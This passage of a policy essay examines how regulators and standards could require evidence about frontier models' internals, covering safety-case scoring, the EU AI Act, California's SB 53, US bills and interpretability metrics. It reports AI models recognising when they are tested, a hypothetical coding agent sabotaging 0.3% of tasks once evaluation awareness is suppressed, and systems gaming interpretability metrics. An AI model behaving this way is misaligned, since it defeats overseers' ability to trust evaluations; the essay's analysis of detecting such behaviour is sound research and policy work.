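| Revocation readiness | Are there triggers and procedures for withdrawing the system? |

Each component v scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 if it is not. The overall result for a deployment D is the lowest of the six:

VC(D) = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

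A zero on any component therefore blocks deployment, however strong the others are. If all six components score one, an authority may consider approval but does not have to grant it.

Konrad and colleagues use medicine to show that an average score could hide a weakness that the lowest score reveals. They rate medicine's approval process and accountability highly but its monitoring poorly, citing a review in which only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had a prospective study for monitoring after release.

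The rule improves on a single pass mark because excellent test results can't make up for missing safeguards. The requirement for withdrawal triggers is particularly useful, since a release decision may prove wrong. But someone still has to decide when a component is "sufficiently documented". A developer could produce six impressive documents and score 1 on every component, even if some of the procedures would not work in an emergency.

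The proposal is also better suited to approving specific uses than to releasing a frontier model. A hospital can monitor its system's advice, but it can't easily discover a hidden flaw in the underlying model, and that flaw could affect thousands of other deployments. The comparison with surgeons is also weaker for frontier models, because licensing bodies have long experience of how surgeons fail and can follow one surgeon's results for years, while a developer may replace its model within weeks.

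Konrad and colleagues accept that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, and they call such evidence necessary where nothing else is reliable. Yet none of their six components specifically requires it, so a deployment could score 1 on all of them even if nobody had looked inside the model. They defend the limited role of interpretability with a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting a hazard in a model's internals and the model's output behaviour. This is good evidence that detecting a problem is different from fixing it, but a regulator can refuse to release a model without knowing how to fix it. For frontier models, a regulator could add a seventh component that measures whether someone has tested for the most serious hidden flaws, using internal evidence and known error rates.

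### Who judges the argument

Critics of safety cases object that developers judge their own arguments. The developer chooses the evidence, decides whether the case is convincing, and may lose customers if it delays release. Pass marks have the same problem when the developer runs the tests.

OpenAI's guidelines reportedly require a member of another team to write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and independently estimates the risk. The training team must respond to it. The senior reviewers include the safety lead, the chief scientist and a research head or vice-president, and each can veto the training run. Requiring dissent is valuable because it gives someone the job of finding what the argument leaves out, but the dissenter and everyone with a veto still work for the company.

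Supporters of safety cases reply that outsiders can review them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments help develop independent reviewers and consider using safety cases to judge compliance with future rules. Some of this review has begun. Anthropic has plans for embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, so it has the skills to check claims about a model's internals.

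External review answers the objection only if the reviewers can test the argument and affect the decision. In the invented example, they would need to plant flaws that the developer had not seen, choose the starting probability, and receive the results of every audit. They should also finish before release. If the developer is allowed to release the model despite their objections, it should at least have to publish those objections and its reply the same day.

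## What laws and technical standards ask for

A developer can withdraw any access or veto that it grants voluntarily, so outside review before release ultimately depends on law. The main European and American laws on frontier models mostly require developers to test, document and disclose, and largely leave the choice of tests to them. None requires a developer to show that it understands a model's internal workings.

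The table shows whether each law, bill or standard requires evidence about a model's internals, names a metric for that evidence, and sets a threshold that the model or the evidence must reach. Many of these texts use limits on computing power to define which models they cover, but the table does not count those limits as thresholds.

| Text | Status, December 2026 | Evidence about internals | Metric | Threshold |
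|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Enacted | Not required | Accuracy of the system only | None for understanding |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary, linked to the AI Act | No method required | Provider chooses | Provider sets its own risk tiers |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Not required | Developer chooses | Developer sets its own |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill, since revised | Not in its rules for frameworks or verifiers' plans | Verifiers propose their own | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk |
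| MONITOR Act | Bill | None reported | None reported | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | None reported | None reported | Government would set safety standards |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Published | Describes methods | None required | None |
| IEEE 7001 | Published | Not required for users' explanations | Levels of transparency | Adopter chooses the level |
| IEEE P2976 | Draft | Would define "explainable" | Planned criteria | Planned classes |
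| NIST's AI framework | Voluntary guidance | Suggests some methods | None required | None |
| European standards for the AI Act | In preparation | Follow the Act's rules for high-risk systems | Not for frontier internals | Not for frontier internals |

### Article 13 and the word "interpret"

People sometimes cite Article 13 of the EU AI Act as a legal requirement for interpretability. The article requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as an employer or a bank. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment and credit scoring, and AI safety components in some regulated products.

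The provider complies mainly by supplying instructions for use. These cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, the known circumstances in which the system could cause harm, and the arrangements for human oversight. Where applicable, they also include information that helps to explain the output. If a recruitment system gives an applicant 62 out of 100, the employer needs to know what the score measures, how often it is wrong and for which applicants it is unreliable. A provider could learn all of this by studying the system's outputs, without recording its internal activations.

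Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions the right to have the deployer explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Neither article would require anyone to find out whether the underlying model has a hidden aim.

Article 13 can still affect a frontier model indirectly. If a company builds a recruitment system on one, the system must meet the rules for high-risk uses, and the company may need information from the model's developer. The same model offered as a general assistant does not become high-risk just because it is powerful. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until August 2028 for some systems.

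### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act covers frontier models in a separate chapter, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires providers of such models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No standardised protocol exists for interpretability, so this duty currently applies more to tests of a model's outputs. If such protocols are developed, the duty could extend to internal analysis without an amendment to the Act.

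Most providers are expected to show compliance through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers risks such as loss of control and help with cyberattacks. The chapter's example evaluation methods include red-teaming and model organisms. Providers who follow it must also reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. They could use probes or steering for this, but may choose other methods.

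Martino Lena (2026) criticises this freedom in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. The Code sets out the stages at which providers must disclose information but lets them decide what is relevant. Some sections require providers to justify their criteria for accepting a risk, but providers can also decide what counts as an adequate justification.

One of her examples is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released even though it reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard. That choice may be defensible, but alignment is the property that output tests are worst at establishing. A rule specifying what evidence a provider needs before relying on alignment would be more useful than a general duty to give reasons.

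The Code may require more than its wording suggests. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Code favours interpreting its commitments according to their purpose, because AI develops so quickly. A provider that knows its model can tell when it is being tested would then be unlikely to comply by running more of the same tests. This argument is reasonable, but the provider would still have to decide how to deal with the problem.

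Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce the rules for these models. As Martino Lena explains, Articles 91 to 93 let it demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Article 92 also lets it request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

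The article does not mention weights or activations, but its wording may be broad enough to cover them. If so, the AI Office could test a provider's internal findings with its own probes and controls. This would verify an explanation better than another document from the provider would. But the Office's power to run such an evaluation does not require the provider to have done one before release, and the Office would still have to decide what result was good enough.

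### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played.

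Under SB 53, the developer defines the thresholds in its own framework. The law does not require it to use interpretability or to explain why it did not, so a developer could publish a compliant framework and release report based entirely on output tests. But a developer must follow the framework it publishes, so a promise to test the model's internals could become enforceable.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the reasoning behind this approach. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify what they say. The aim is to produce evidence that lawmakers can use later. The approach avoids writing a poor test into law, but without a common measure, officials may be able to verify only that a company did what it said, not that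 it did enough.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. One type is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Evidence from inside the model could help reveal such an incident, but developers only have to report incidents once they have found them, and a developer that never looks inside the model may find fewer.

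Other states have taken a similar approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a wider consensus on publishing safety frameworks. It is much harder to agree on what these frameworks should prove.

### Three bills in Congress

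By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in who would test the models and who would decide what a model has to achieve.

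The original *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced in July, would require assessment without naming a metric. A private body could apply for a licence as an independent verification organisation. It would send the government a plan setting out its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and how it would keep them up to date. It would then assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

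A verifier could lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out not to control catastrophic risk adequately. This would give verifiers a reason to adopt internal tests when output tests become unreliable, but it could also lead them to use measures that can't be compared with one another. The government would set minimum requirements for assessments, and much would depend on how specific these were.

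The July text defines adequate control of risk by comparing a model's expected benefits with its catastrophic risks, weighing each by its likelihood and size. Suppose a serious hidden flaw would cause $100 billion of damage. If a clean audit leaves a 1.2% chance of a flaw, the expected loss is 0.012 × $100 billion, or $1.2 billion. If the audit finds natural flaws only half the time, that chance is about 5.5% in the earlier example, and the expected loss is $5.5 billion. A model with expected benefits of $3 billion would pass on the first estimate and fail on the second. Whether a model passes can therefore depend on the audit's error rate, which the text gives no method for measuring.

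Hashim and colleagues describe the revised FRONTIER Act, now led by Representative Lori Trahan, as the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is stricter. It would also rely on independent verification organisations, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues do not mention a requirement in either bill to explain a model's internals.

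The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and greater transparency among the main requirements, but not interpretability. The government could perhaps include evidence from model internals in the standards it set later. These standards would be easier to update than a metric written into the bill, but would leave the hardest decision to the regulator.

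The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". CAISI could use that wording to demand better understanding of a model, but someone could also meet the requirement by approving the model's actions without knowing why it took them.

Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. At its recent pace of one system card every 33 days, Anthropic would publish about 16 more before the main rules applied.

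### The coding agent under these rules

The hypothetical coding agent from earlier committed no sabotage in 3,000 ordinary trials, but it sabotaged 0.3% of tasks when the developer suppressed its suspicion that it was being tested. Only the second figure depends on evidence about the agent's internals, and the laws and bills would treat it differently.

Under SB 53, the developer would not have to run the second set of trials. If it did, it might argue that the result fell outside its duties, because the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But the law also bars materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the developer could not safely hide the result if sabotage might cause harm on that scale.

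The EU Code would make it harder for the provider to ignore signs that the agent recognised the tests. But the provider could respond with more realistic tests, and it would set its own criteria for accepting the remaining risk. Under the original FRONTIER Act, the outcome would depend on the methods in the verifier's plan. Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act could run the second trials themselves, but would still need a standard for deciding whether 0.3% was too high.

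### What the technical standards cover

Technical standards could supply the definitions and tests that these laws leave out. Existing standards mostly cover how to explain a system to the people who use it, inspect it or are affected by it. Such explanations are useful, but they may not help anyone rule out hidden behaviour in a frontier model.

In 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification, which is the type of document they use when a subject is still developing. It sets out methods for making AI systems explainable and relates them to the needs of different people over a system's life. Its scope is broad enough to include frontier models, and a developer could use its vocabulary in a system card. But it does not provide a score for judging whether anyone understands such a model well enough to release it.

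IEEE 7001, from the engineering association IEEE, comes closer to a measurable standard. It defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, with separate scales for groups such as users, accident investigators and certification bodies. A manual can satisfy a low level for users, while higher levels require that users can ask the system why it did something or what it would do in a given situation. The organisation applying the standard decides which level it needs.

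A product built on a frontier model could fall within IEEE 7001, since the standard covers software as well as robots. A language model can give a fluent answer to "Why did you do that?" whether or not the answer describes the real cause. A high transparency level for users therefore shows that an explanation is available, but doesn't show that it is faithful.

IEEE P2976 is a more ambitious project, intended to define what makes an AI method or system explainable and to distinguish partial from full explainability. The "P" means that it is not yet an approved standard, so developers cannot certify a model against it. Its broad scope could include frontier models, but current methods would not support a claim that one is fully explainable.

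In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published non-binding guidance that proposed four principles for explainable AI. A system should give reasons for its outputs, its users should be able to understand those reasons, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system works, and the system should recognise the limits of its knowledge. The third principle is close to faithfulness, but NIST set no required score for it.

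NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework uses "explainability" for the mechanisms behind a system's operation and "interpretability" for the meaning of its output. Most researchers who study model internals use these words differently, so a developer could report good "interpretability" in NIST's sense without having examined any features or circuits. A rule that uses the word should specify what evidence developers must provide.

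NIST's framework applies to AI in general, including frontier models, but is voluntary. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI suggests techniques such as analysing a model's internal representations of text and using gradients to estimate which inputs affected an output. Of these standards, it comes closest to recommending internal analysis of language models, but the developer still chooses the technique and judges the result.

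The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, but the work has taken longer than planned. One draft covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the Commission formally recognises a standard, a company that follows it can be legally presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. The Commission requested these standards for high-risk systems, so they will not by themselves fill the gap in Article 55 for frontier models.

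### The case for disclosure

Anthropic opposed regulations requiring interpretable models well before it used interpretability in release decisions. In a submission to a US government consultation, Anthropic (2023) argued that companies could not yet comply with such regulations, but did not rule them out for the future. It also recommended public funding for interpretability research.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei hoped for a kind of brain scan that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a model, such as tendencies to lie or seek power. He thought interpretability would probably reach this point within 5–10 years, but wrote that the practice was still so undeveloped that it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do".

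He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and the public could see which ones were acting more responsibly. He also supported controls on exports of advanced chips to China, partly because a lead of a year or two might give interpretability time to mature before the most powerful systems arrived.

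His objection is convincing against a law requiring every model to pass a brain scan, because nobody could specify the scan and a regulator might end up approving whatever the developer's tools produced. It is less convincing against narrower requirements. A regulator could now ask for the results of a sabotage test with and without suppression of the model's evaluation awareness, along with the controls. The developer would know what to do, even if the regulator had not decided what result should prevent release.

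Disclosure also achieves less if the law does not specify what to disclose. SB 53 lacks even the modest requirement that Amodei proposed, because a developer can comply without describing how it uses interpretability. A law could correct this by requiring every developer to state what its internal tests covered, or that it ran none.

### How Amodei's position changed

By June 2026, Amodei was calling for more than disclosure. He wanted mandatory testing for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the government the power to stop or discourage the release of any model with a significant risk of causing a catastrophe.

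Amodei says he was more cautious about mandatory rules in 2023 and 2024 because, although the broad dangers were foreseeable, it was less clear what form they would take or how to test for them. A law written too early might have imposed costs without reducing the risks. By his reasoning, the case for mandatory rules grows stronger as the tests improve. Tests for some dangerous capabilities have improved enough to persuade him, but that does not show whether tests of a model's internals have improved enough too.

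Anthropic's lobbying has not always matched what it calls for in public. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. This criticism is about the government's power to act, but it is also relevant to interpretability metrics, because a metric would matter little if nobody could act on a bad result.

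*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier more generally. Interpretability is not one of the five, although Amodei writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on how well people can look inside it. Evidence about a model's internals could fit under risk assessment or auditing, so a law could require an answer about a risk without requiring a particular research method.

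### The case for binding standards

Supporters of stronger rules object to leaving companies in charge of the standard. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked for enforceable safety standards set by the government and compulsory, independent audits. The coalition argued that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose. It did not ask for a particular interpretability metric.

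This argument is strong where a company benefits from not testing its model. A probe that finds frequent evaluation awareness could delay a profitable release, and a developer that never builds the probe has no such finding to explain. Requiring developers to run specified internal tests would remove this advantage. The requirement would need to cover all frontier developers, because otherwise those with the best interpretability teams would have the most unfavourable findings to report.

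The main objection to binding rules is that they may require tests that do not exist. The Washington Examiner commentary *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* makes this argument for licensing private verifiers, saying that evaluators can learn a lot from testing a model but cannot tell when they have tested enough to call it safe. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom supports independent verification, similarly argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that fixed rules will not keep up with a technology that is hard to measure.

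Competition between verifiers may help develop better tests, but it does not establish which test is right. If developers can choose their verifier, they may prefer the least demanding one. The original FRONTIER Act would counter this by revoking verifiers' licences if models they verified prove unsafe. This sanction is useful for failures that become visible, but it may come too late to prevent a rare catastrophe.

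Industry groups also object that regulation could expose trade secrets. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, who warned of this risk from the audits and data-sharing rules in an earlier version of the bill. Requiring white-box access would increase the concern, but supervised work on the developer's own systems would reduce it. The concern is therefore more a reason to control access than to forbid it.

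### Procurement and public funding

Governments can also encourage interpretability without making it a condition for every release. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends grants, prizes, tax credits and promises to buy successful tools. It also proposes research agreements under which government experts would look for security weaknesses in models and interpretability researchers would help fix them.

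The memo's other main proposal is that federal agencies prefer interpretable AI when they buy systems for high-stakes work. An agency could count poor understanding of a model as a cost. Suppose two systems perform equally well, but one costs $10 million and the other $11 million. If the agency puts the cost of the risk from understanding the cheaper system less well at $2 million, the more expensive one is the better purchase.

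Such a rule would give developers a commercial reason to invest in interpretability, and a company that could not meet it would lose a contract instead of having to withdraw its model. But the agency would need some basis for the $2 million. The memo acknowledges that its proposal requires ranking companies' interpretability efforts, that this is currently difficult, and that disclosure might not provide enough information to do it. Procurement therefore makes the consequences of a bad measurement less severe, but the agency would still have to measure interpretability efforts.

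Public funding has less of this problem because a government can pay for several competing methods before it knows which is best. It is the easiest of these measures to justify now. It would also help train people outside the companies to check developers' results. But funding alone would not oblige a developer to use a successful tool, or to delay a release if the results were alarming.

### Who would write a common standard

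The Federation of American Scientists suggests that NIST could begin work on standard metrics and benchmarks for interpretability, though it says this may be premature. It also cites a proposal by AI researchers for a NIST working group on interpretability and control. Such a group's remit would include the analysis of models' internals. Its guidance would probably be voluntary at first, but a regulator or purchasing agency could later adopt it.

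Hashim and colleagues report that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have also called for standards, in their case to keep people in control as AI approaches superintelligence. Such standards could include internal analysis, since people can hardly be sure of controlling a model whose aims they cannot check. But they could also rely on containment and monitoring alone.

An industry body would have the expertise to write detailed tests and could revise them quickly, but its members would be writing the rules for their own releases. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, already lets developers share safety practices, but it has no public authority to block a model's release. A government could use an industry standard for test methods, set the required error rates itself, and give outside evaluators the right to test compliance.

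A government body would need enough capacity to evaluate models on time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a federal proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute notes that there are only about five frontier companies, so having the government assess models might be faster and more independent than building a new market of private assessors.

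Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. The auditors will have to choose their methods before any of the three bills becomes law and without an agreed standard for internal evidence. The methods they accept in their first audits could become the working standard. Each auditor should therefore publish which internal tests it ran and why it considered them sufficient.

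## Why common metrics are hard to agree, and what could be agreed

Interpretability researchers have not agreed on a metric that auditors could adopt. The researchers disagree partly because the problem is hard and partly because a common metric would suit some people and companies better than others.

### Researchers want different things

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind judges its work by proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for a goal with future ones. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's alignment tests found a misalignment rate of 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a pattern linked to that recognition from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%. They derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts and had a very incomplete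 picture of what was happening in the model. The team counts this as a success because it partly repaired a broken test.

The team came to this view after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It compared them by how accurately they rebuilt activations for a given number of active features. Some designs reduced the error, but the team could not say what a smaller error meant or how small it needed to be.

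*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the aim of fully understanding how models work. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues that outputs alone often can't settle whether a model is scheming, and that a safety method is more likely to keep working on later models if people know why it works. His tests of an explanation include causal scrubbing and a test that replaces the model's activations with ones the explanation predicts, then checks whether the model still performs well. Every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest metrics his field can devise, so researchers use weaker ones and tighten them as methods improve.

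The Sonnet experiment would score close to zero on Gao's measures because it explains almost none of the model's computation. Nanda's team would give little credit for a fully explained small model unless the explanation helped with some task.

Barez and colleagues identify six research orientations and list the metrics that matter most to each. They also rate how well each would hold up against a deceptive model.

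| Orientation | Aim | Main metrics | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Useful safety measures now, without complete understanding | Performance on proxy tasks | Medium |
| Ambitious | Complete causal understanding | Faithfulness, and whether the explanation predicts what the model does | High |
| Developmental | An account of how abilities form in training | Signs of sudden transitions that match the formation of mechanisms | Unknown |
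| Across time | Prediction and control of behaviour through training | Accuracy of forecasts and effect of interventions | Unknown |
| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | Match between self-reports and actual mechanisms | Low |
| Automated | Analysis of large models with little human labour | Coverage, scalability, robustness and faithfulness | Low |

The ambitious programme has the only "high" rating against deception, but Barez and colleagues rate its scalability as low. A regulator who wants protection against a deceptive frontier model can't just pick that programme, because its methods don't yet work on models that large.

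The two camps are closer in practice than their aims suggest. Google DeepMind's team accepts proxy tasks that test understanding if the explanation makes a prediction that could fail. If a single direction in the activations controls refusal, for example, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests. An explanation can also fail Gao's replacement tests. A sceptical commenter on Gao's post called full human understanding of a model unattainable, but thought it quite plausible that they and Gao hardly disagreed about what to do. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both programmes, argues that each gets something important right and misses something.

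A regulator also has a narrower purpose than the whole field. If it needs to know whether a coding agent sabotages its tasks, it can choose a metric for that question without settling what interpretability is for. Different aims are a good reason not to expect one metric for everything, but they don't prevent agreement on how to answer a particular question.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

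Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They trained a network to compute XOR, which means answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. The network was small enough, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, for them to list and test every possible circuit.

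Researchers found 85 circuits in a neural network that could each compute XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a simple logical step, such as "both inputs are on". On average, 535.8 interpretations fitted a circuit's activations, making 45,543 across all 85 circuits.

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Several algorithms compute XOR, such as "at least one input is on, but not both" and "the first is on and the second is off, or the reverse". Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and checked whether changing a step in the network had the same effect as changing it in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. Most of the explanations from the two approaches were incompatible with each other.

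As the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers left out the largest circuits to save time. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

More encouragingly, the number of explanations per function fell when a network had to learn several logical functions at once, although the decline was no longer significant beyond four functions. Frontier models perform far more than four tasks, so they may have fewer rival explanations. Even so, a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that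 anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in published research. Two peer-reviewed studies of how small networks learn group operations reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their experimental methods had made the two studies impossible to compare.

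Some researchers reply that an explanation need not be unique. Engineers can rely on either of two formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This reasoning works when rival explanations give the same predictions in every case that matters. But one explanation might be that an agent leaves files alone because it checks for permission, and another that it does so because the prompt resembles a test. Both could fit every test transcript yet predict different behaviour when the agent works for a customer. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, since Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments.

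A regulator should not treat a perfect score as proof that the developer has found the correct explanation. The developer should say which rival explanations it considered, in which cases they predict different behaviour, and what happened when it tested those cases.

### Reasonable weightings reverse the ranking

Even if everyone measured the same properties, they would still have to decide how much each one matters. In this invented example, two methods have scores for faithfulness and stability.

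| Method | Faithfulness | Stability | Equal weights | 80% weight on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

B ranks first with equal weights, but A ranks first if faithfulness counts for 80%. The ranking changes at a weight of about 71%. Both weightings are defensible. An auditor confirming one finding about one model may care mostly about faithfulness, while a regulator comparing several releases needs results that don't change with the random seed.

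The ranking can also change when the weights stay the same. Suppose a looser rule for matching features between seeds raises A's stability to 0.7 and B's to 0.85. With equal weights, A now ranks first, with 0.80 to B's 0.775, although neither method has changed. Barez and colleagues' framework has five dimensions, so the ranking could reverse in more ways.

The best remedy is to set a minimum for each property, as in Verification Coverage, instead of averaging the scores. If both minimums are 0.6, B passes and A fails on its original stability score, however high its faithfulness. Someone still has to choose the minimums, and a faithfulness minimum of 0.8 would exclude B, but everyone can see what the chosen minimums require.

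### A metric loses value once people aim at it

This problem is known as Goodhart's law. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss strategic deception, and a team working only to raise that score might never notice.

People can also raise a score without improving what is being tested. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) examines tests of explanation methods where several test settings are generally accepted. Its procedure searches those settings for the one that gives a method the highest score, and a second version manipulates the scores of several methods together. Slight changes in the settings can greatly change the result.

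Suppose a method's score averages 0.70 over ten accepted settings, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of the ten will be about 0.78 on average. A developer could search all ten settings and report only the best score without breaking any rule about which settings are acceptable.

Training a model towards a metric changes what the metric measures. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them, which could spare users some confusing results. However, agreement produced by training is much weaker evidence that the explanations are right, because the methods may now share the same error. Barez and colleagues warn of a similar problem in automated research, where AI systems analyse models that later analyse other models. The systems could learn to score well on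 interpretability metrics without improving understanding.

Gao replies that metrics always turn out to have flaws and that a healthy field replaces them. He also thinks gaming is not yet the main problem, because the strongest metrics are still far from being met. That may be true in research, where a gamed metric wastes some time, but in a release decision it could lead to a dangerous model being released before anyone replaces the test. Besides fixing the settings in advance, an outside body should therefore keep some test cases secret and change them regularly. It should also keep a few cases the same from year to year, so that people can tell whether a higher score reflects better tools or easier tests.

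### Developers differ in methods, secrets and commercial interests

The leading companies have invested in different tools. Nanda's team has reduced its work on sparse autoencoders. Gao and his colleagues train small models from scratch with few connections, so that the circuits are easier to read. Gao says Anthropic's circuit tracing gives up some rigour to work on frontier models. A common metric based on the simplicity of circuits would suit Gao's approach, while one based on usefulness in a pre-release audit would suit Anthropic's.

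Secrecy limits which metrics outsiders can calculate. The developmental and across-time orientations need training checkpoints, which Barez and colleagues say are difficult to obtain. For most frontier models, only the developer can calculate a metric that needs checkpoints.

The evidence for commercial motives is more indirect. A company has a reason to resist a metric that could delay its model's release or rank it below a competitor's, but that doesn't show that such resistance has prevented agreement. Academic incentives probably matter too. Gao observes that nobody wants to publish a result that meets a stricter standard but looks no more impressive than earlier ones. Lan and colleagues add that checking other people's work brings much less prestige than publishing something new.

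Companies share some of their methods. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the Sonnet 4.5 work, compared his approach with Google DeepMind's for the post in which Nanda's team set out its programme. A metric can also be based only on results, such as whether a team found a hidden flaw. Each company could then use its own tools and keep their details private.

### The precedent of explainable AI

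Researchers in the older field of explainable AI faced many of these problems first. They mostly explain single predictions by scoring how much each input contributed, for example how much an applicant's income or past bankruptcy influenced a loan decision. LIME and SHAP are two popular methods for doing this.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One data scientist described two conflicting explanations, one in which bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and one in which it counted against refusal.

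The researchers turned the interviewees' descriptions into six measures of agreement. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of inputs that appear in both explanations' lists of the k most important:

feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

Feature agreement is the fraction of inputs that appear in both explanations' lists, while rank agreement counts only those that also have the same position in both. If two lists of five share three inputs, but only one is in the same position, feature agreement is 3/5 = 0.6 and rank agreement is 1/5 = 0.2. So people who agree that two explanations differ can still report very different amounts of disagreement if they use different measures.

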